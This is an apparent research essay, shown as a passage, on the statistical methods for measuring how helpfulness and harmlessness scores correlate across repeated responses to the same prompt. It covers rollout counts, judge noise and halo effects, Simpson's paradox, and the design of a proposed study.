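*y*ₚᵢ = constant + *β*(within) · (*x*ₚᵢ − *x̄*ₚ) + *β*(between) · *x̄*ₚ + prompt effect + error

*Bidirectional Associations Between Autonomic Function, Sleep Quality, and Daily Fatigue* uses this method for people with long COVID. It tests whether the difference between a person's heart rate variability on a given night and their own average predicts their symptoms the next day. Each person's average enters the model separately, so lasting differences between people don't affect the result.

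In the worked example with prompts A, B and C, the slope within prompts is +1 and the slope between them is −2/3. Together, these slopes reproduce all nine harmlessness scores exactly. For the first response to prompt A, the prediction is 7 − 1 − (2/3)(3) = 4, its actual score. A regression with only one slope gives −0.5, which matches neither the slope within prompts nor the slope between them.

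Mundlak's method requires choosing one score to predict the other, although neither causes the other. Random errors in the predictor also flatten the slope. The two-outcome model treats both scores alike, so it is better for estimating the correlation itself.

### Prompts with opposite relations

The model so far uses the same within-prompt correlation for every prompt, but the correlation probably varies. On a question about cooking squash, a careless answer might be both useless and unsafe because it leaves out that some squash is poisonous. On a request for help with a burglary, more useful answers are more harmful. If half the prompts in a test have a correlation of +0.6 and the other half −0.6, the average is zero, just as it would be if the scores were unrelated on every prompt.

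We can allow for this by giving each prompt its own within-prompt covariance matrix. *Understanding and Reducing Appearance Anxiety for Social Media Users* does this for people instead of prompts. Each person's variances and covariance depend partly on a personal trait and partly on unexplained differences between people. For language models, the type of prompt could take the place of the trait. We could then estimate the average correlation for each type and how much prompts of the same type differ.

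The average also depends on how researchers weight the prompts. If they add up the covariances, a prompt whose scores vary twice as much on both goals counts four times as much, and a prompt that the model always refuses in the same words adds nothing. A few prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with could therefore determine the result for a whole test set.

### How many rollouts?

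Estimates for single prompts are very unreliable when there are only a few rollouts. Student (1908), in *Probable Error of a Correlation Coefficient*, showed how unreliable correlations from small samples can be. He divided the heights and middle-finger lengths of 3,000 criminals into 750 samples of four people. To see what happens when there is no relation, he paired the heights in each sample with the finger lengths in the next. The resulting correlations were spread almost evenly between −1 and 1.

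Student guessed that for *n* pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values, the probability density of the correlation *r* is proportional to

(1 − *r*²)^((*n* − 4)/2)

The statistician R. A. Fisher later confirmed this with a geometrical argument. When *n* is 4, the exponent is zero and every correlation is equally likely, so a correlation of −0.9 among four rollouts is no more surprising than one of 0.1. Half of all prompts will have a correlation beyond ±0.5 by chance.

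Researchers therefore have to combine prompts. If they have *P* prompts with *n* rollouts each, and the prompts' true correlations differ with a standard deviation of *τ*, the variance of the estimated average is roughly

*τ*²/*P* + 1/(*P*(*n* − 1))

The table compares ways of dividing 2,000 responses, assuming *τ* is 0.4. The last two columns are for a single prompt on which the scores are unrelated.

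| Rollouts per prompt | Prompts | Standard error of the average | Standard error for one prompt | Chance of a correlation beyond ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.034 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 500 | 0.031 | 0.58 | 50% |
| 10 | 200 | 0.037 | 0.33 | 14% |
| 20 | 100 | 0.046 | 0.23 | 2.5% |

Four rollouts per prompt are enough to estimate the average correlation, so data from GRPO training can be used for this, but they give poor evidence of whether the correlation differs between prompts. Student also drew samples from the original table, where height and finger length had a correlation of 0.66. His results for samples of four imply that if half the prompts had a correlation of +0.66 and half −0.66, the observed correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.73, compared with 0.58 if all the true correlations were zero. With samples of eight, the figures are 0.67 and 0.38, which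 are much easier to tell apart.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) faced a similar choice when they used test data to predict how well a reward model would work in training. For a fixed number of responses, collecting more per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the dataset grew. When they instead fixed the number of comparisons annotators could make, the benefit faded quickly or disappeared.

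Averaging the correlations of single prompts also biases the result towards zero. The samples of four from Student's original table had an average correlation of only 0.56, and the samples of eight 0.61. His coarse measurements account for a little of the shortfall. Singhal and colleagues averaged their correlations between length and reward over sets of eight responses, so their results were probably slightly too small for the same reason. Researchers can avoid most of the bias by adding up the covariances and variances across prompts, then computing one correlation.

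With real scores, the correlation can also be undefined. This happened in five of Student's samples because all four people fell into the same class on one measurement. It will happen far more often when graders score harmlessness from 0 to 3.

### Where responses vary

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models switch between refusing and complying when given the same harmful prompt repeatedly. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and sampled 20 responses to each prompt from each model, five at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

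Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got responses with more than one label. On the rest, roughly three quarters of the prompts, all 20 responses had the same label. A correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness on those prompts could come only from differences among responses with the same label, such as one refusal being more useful than another.

Many of the changes were also small. On average, 24.9% of prompts changed label, but the figure falls to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals. A change from a refusal to a partial answer may well make a response more helpful without making it less safe.

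Copyright requests were by far the least stable. In 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, compared with 22% of prompts about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that model responses vary where it is unclear what counts as harm. A within-prompt correlation from this dataset would therefore largely describe requests for song lyrics and book passages, and applying it to requests about weapons would be a mistake.

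We can get a rough idea of that correlation from three unstable prompts whose labels Larsen lists. The table uses the earlier invented scores: helpfulness 1 and safety 3 for a refusal, 3 and 3 for a partial answer, and 4 and 1 for full compliance.

| Request | Refusals | Partial answers | Full compliance | Correlation with these scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted content | 2 | 11 | 7 | −0.73 |
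| Harmful instructions | 3 | 9 | 8 | −0.74 |
| Copyrighted passage | 10 | 7 | 3 | −0.65 |

These 20 responses mix four temperatures, which is like mixing four slightly different policies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the five responses to the same prompt differed in label for 5% of prompts at temperature 0 and 24% at temperature 1. A study of the within-prompt relation should therefore compare only responses sampled at the same temperature.

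Some of the changes come from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same response all five times to 154 of the prompts, and the judge still labelled nine of these sets inconsistently. The judge probably makes more such errors than this, because the check can only detect them when the responses match exactly.

Nobody seems to have published how much of the variance in current models' helpfulness and harmlessness scores is between prompts and how much is between repeated samples from the same prompt. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) provide figures for a different task in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, worded the request in ten ways, and sampled 100 responses to each wording. Repeated sampling accounted for 10.6% of the variance in how original the ideas were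 and 33.7% of the variance in how many there were.

Those percentages are shares of a total variance that includes differences between models. With those differences removed, repeated sampling accounts for 18% of the remaining variance in originality and 69% of the remaining variance in the number of ideas. The second figure is high partly because all ten prompts asked for the same thing. Two scores for the same responses can differ widely in how much they vary within prompts, so a small pilot study is worth doing before deciding how many rollouts to collect.

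### Noise in the scores

Random errors in scoring make a correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose each score is the sum of a true value and an unrelated error. The errors leave the covariance unchanged but increase both variances, and so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*ₓ*R*ᵧ)

where *R*ₓ and *R*ᵧ are the reliabilities of the two scores. A true correlation of −0.6 appears as −0.3 if both reliabilities are 0.5. Collecting more rollouts makes the estimate more precise, but it will still be centred on −0.3.

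This formula uses the reliabilities within prompts, which are usually lower than the reliabilities researchers report. If the true scores have a variance of 4 between prompts and 1 within them, and the errors have a variance of 1, the reliability is 5/6 over the whole dataset but 1/2 within prompts. Graders may therefore agree well about which prompts get dangerous responses and still be poor at telling which of two responses to the same prompt is more dangerous.

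Averaging several independent ratings raises reliability. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75, and a true correlation of −0.6 would appear as −0.45.

A judge's general strictness matters less for estimating the within-prompt relation than for benchmarks. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge the safety of 141 responses. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety rating, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Random variation between repeated judgments of the same response contributed less than 0.5%, because it averages out.

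Messing's advice to spend money on more judges rather than repeated judgments is sound for a benchmark average, but a study of the within-prompt correlation may need both. If one judge scores every rollout of a prompt and is equally strict with all of them, subtracting the prompt's average removes the effect of that strictness, but not disagreements between judges about particular responses. Random variation between repeated judgments also matters, because it makes each score less reliable and so shrinks the correlation, however many responses there are.

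A judge's strictness becomes a problem when the judge can only answer "harmful" or "not harmful". In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge applied them to six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Changes in surface wording alone produced differences of up to 20.1 points. For GPT-4.1, whose responses the judge seldom called harmful, the range across all 12 versions was only 2.1 points.

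A stricter version of the instructions can make all the rollouts of a prompt harmful, which removes the variation in safety and leaves the correlation undefined. A more lenient version can restore that variation. The harmful share changed most for copyright, by up to 39.6 points, and didn't change for harassment. Larsen's models were also least consistent on copyright, so the prompts with the most variation to study may have the least trustworthy scores. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell which version of the instructions was the most accurate.

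### Errors that affect both scores

The formula for random errors assumes that mistakes about helpfulness are unrelated to mistakes about harmlessness. This is doubtful if the same judge gives both scores. People who like one thing about a person or text tend to rate its other qualities too highly, which E. L. Thorndike documented in 1920 and psychologists call the *halo effect*. If a judge is impressed by a response's confident tone and raises both scores, this adds a positive covariance. When the errors have a correlation *c*, the formula becomes

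observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*ₓ*R*ᵧ) + *c* × √((1 − *R*ₓ)(1 − *R*ᵧ))

*LLM Judges as Raters (2026)* gives an idea of how large *c* might be. It examines models that scored several qualities of the same essays. After allowing for the overall quality of each essay, the judges' scores for different qualities still had an average correlation of 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The table shows the effect of such errors when both reliabilities are 0.5:

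| True correlation | Unrelated errors | Errors correlated at 0.26 | Errors correlated at 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.30 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| −0.3 | −0.15 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.13 | +0.25 |

A judge with a strong halo effect could therefore make a moderate trade-off look like a weak positive relation. The values of *c* are only a rough guide, because *LLM Judges as Raters* also reports that the same human raters' halo scores ranged from 0 to 0.26 when calculated one way and from 0.36 to 0.59 when calculated another.

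A judge's errors on the two ratings could also be negatively correlated. If a judge mistakes a list of chemicals for a working recipe for a dangerous gas, it might rate the answer as more helpful and less harmless than it is. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of shared error is more common in helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, so researchers have no standard correction to subtract.

Asking for each score separately should help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* uses a separate judgment for each criterion as its main method, citing earlier work on halo effects in people and models. But the same model may misread something the same way in both judgments.

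Using different models as judges doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, so together they were only about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be less informative than 2.6 independent ones. These judges were all answering the same question, and errors about two different questions may be less correlated. Still, human raters would be safer, with different people giving each score.

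### A positive correlation with a real conflict

Suppose that researchers have solved all these problems and know the within-prompt correlation exactly. They still don't know whether the prompt involves a value conflict. Consider two prompts with scores from 0 to 10, helpfulness first:

| | Model's responses | Correlation | Best achievable responses | Value conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | (2, 2), (4, 4), (6, 6) | +1 | (8, 5), (5, 8) | Yes |
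| Second prompt | (1, 9), (9, 1) | −1 | (9, 9) | No |

The first prompt might be from someone who wants to stop taking a medicine without seeing a doctor. The model's three answers differ in accuracy, and mistakes make an answer both less helpful and less safe, so the two goals go together up to a point. These answers can't show whether the goals would conflict if the model wrote at an expert's level. One expert answer might give a complete schedule for reducing the dose, while another gives less detail and urges the person to get medical supervision. Neither is better on both scores, so a developer whose model could write both would have to choose between them.

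The second prompt is like the earlier question about dangerous gas, if the model never gave the list of products not to mix. Plaut's agents seem to have been in a similar position, since they didn't learn the safe and helpful strategies in their training data.

A model's responses to a prompt can show any slope between safety and helpfulness, whatever the shape of the frontier (the best achievable combinations of the two). Sampling more responses will reveal the frontier only if the model sometimes produces responses on it.

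*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) tested whether correlations can predict which goals a model can improve together. The study paired helpfulness with each of seven other qualities, such as correctness and truthfulness. Before training, Tsoi and Dönmez had a starting model answer 400 prompts once each and correlated the reward model's scores for the two goals in each pairing. They also counted how often, in pairs of responses from the training data, the response that was better on one goal was worse on the other. The earlier formula, 1 − 2*c*, converts each of these conflict rates, *c*, into a within-prompt correlation.

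| Second goal | Correlation over 400 prompts | Pairs in conflict | Implied correlation within pairs | Did training improve both goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.98 | 3% | +0.95 | At every setting |
| Coherence | +0.91 | 7% | +0.87 | At every setting |
| Shorter answers | +0.16 | 77% | −0.55 | At no setting |
| Honesty | +0.85 | 18% | +0.64 | At no setting |
| Truthfulness | +0.81 | 19% | +0.62 | At no setting |

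For shorter answers, the two correlations have opposite signs. The pooled correlation suggests that helpfulness and brevity go together slightly, while the correlation from pairs suggests a clear trade-off, and training produced one. The two measures also used different responses and different scorers, so the level of comparison may not be the only reason they differ. Still, only the pooled correlation would have misled a developer here.

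Neither measure predicted the results for honesty and truthfulness. Tsoi and Dönmez attribute much of this failure to responses becoming very long and repetitive after training. When they prevented the repetition, both scores rose. The apparent conflict thus came largely from a flaw in how the models generated text, and a positive correlation beforehand did not prevent it.

### Simpson's paradox inside one prompt

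Splitting the data by prompt doesn't necessarily remove Simpson's paradox. Suppose that a model refuses a request three times and complies three times, with these scores:

- refusals: (1, 8), (2, 9), (3, 10)
- compliant answers: (7, 2), (8, 3), (9, 4)

The better refusals give reasons and suggest alternatives, and the better compliant answers include accurate warnings. These additions make the responses more helpful and a little safer. The correlation between helpfulness and safety is +1 within each group and −0.86 over all six responses.

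Comparing refusals with compliant responses helps us decide whether the model should refuse, while comparing refusals with each other helps us learn how to write a better one. Neither comparison gives the true correlation for the prompt. The type of response is one of the things the developer can change, so adjusting for it would hide the difference between refusing and complying.

The two-outcome model can also miss this pattern, because it describes each prompt's responses with a single covariance matrix. Researchers should therefore plot the responses to at least some prompts and report the correlation separately for refusals, partial answers and full answers, as well as for all responses together.

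### A study that would answer the question

A good study would start with separate samples of benign, borderline and harmful prompts. The benign and borderline prompts should come from real conversations, so that the results are relevant to ordinary use. Researchers should classify the prompts before collecting any responses, but should not expect the classification to predict which responses are harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation (2026)* found that labels for prompts matched labels for the resulting exchanges only 57% to 63% of the time, mostly because malicious prompts often got safe responses. The prompts that led to harmful responses also differed between models.

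That is one reason to include several policies. A model trained only for helpfulness, one trained to refuse and one trained for safe-completions would probably cover much more of the range of possible responses than any one of them. Suppose the study has 100 prompts of each type, four models, and 16 rollouts per prompt from each model at a fixed temperature, for a total of 19,200 responses. If *τ* is again 0.4 and we ignore errors in the scores, the earlier formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 for the average correlation for one model and one type of prompt.

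The next step, the reverse of red-teaming, is to search deliberately for responses that score well on both safety and helpfulness. Sampling alone could miss them, so the researchers should also ask skilled writers and other models to improve on the best responses so far. They could pay a bonus for any response that scores at least as high as every other known response on both measures.

One group of people should then rate helpfulness and another harmlessness, without knowing where a response came from. Those who rate helpfulness should ignore whether a response is dangerous, and should score direct help separately from useful alternatives. Three ratings for each score would require about 115,000 judgments if scoring direct help and useful alternatives counts as one task. BeaverTails includes 334,000 safety labels, so this would be expensive but feasible.

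Some prompts will need more raters than others. In *PluriHarms (2026)*, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100 and disagreed most about those of intermediate to high harm. Raters will probably also disagree most about responses to these prompts, where the relation between safety and helpfulness is least obvious.

The estimate also depends on which responses each rater sees. If one person rates all 16 rollouts of a prompt, their strictness cancels out, but they may judge the responses against each other instead of by the rubric. If a different person rates each rollout, differences in strictness add noise. A reasonable compromise would be to assign responses to raters at random and include an effect for each rater in the statistical model.

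The best-scoring response out of dozens often scores highest partly by chance. So researchers should have new raters rescore it, along with the responses that scored closest to it, before reporting that it is best on both safety and helpfulness.

The search can provide stronger evidence against a conflict than for one. If it finds a response that is fully harmless and as helpful as any possible response to the prompt, there is no value conflict on that prompt, at least by those raters' standards. Failing to find one doesn't establish a conflict, because such a response may still exist. If the search succeeds on 85 of 100 borderline prompts, at most 15 of the 100 involve a value conflict, a limit that the correlation can't provide.

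Nobody seems to have published a study with all these features. Huang, Lin and colleagues come closest, with 16, 32 or 64 responses per prompt and a separate judge for each score. But both judges are models, and the safety judge only distinguishes safe from unsafe. They also chart the rewards that a reward model gave to responses at each level of helpfulness. On risky prompts, the most helpful responses tended to get lower rewards, but the chart combines all the prompts, so the pattern could come from differences between prompts. They could compute the within-prompt correlation from the responses they already have.

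Larsen's data would also be an easy place to start. He has released responses from four models to the same 876 prompts, and someone would only need to score the responses for helpfulness and degree of harm. With five responses at each temperature, estimates for single prompts would be poor, but averages for each category of harm could be fairly precise.
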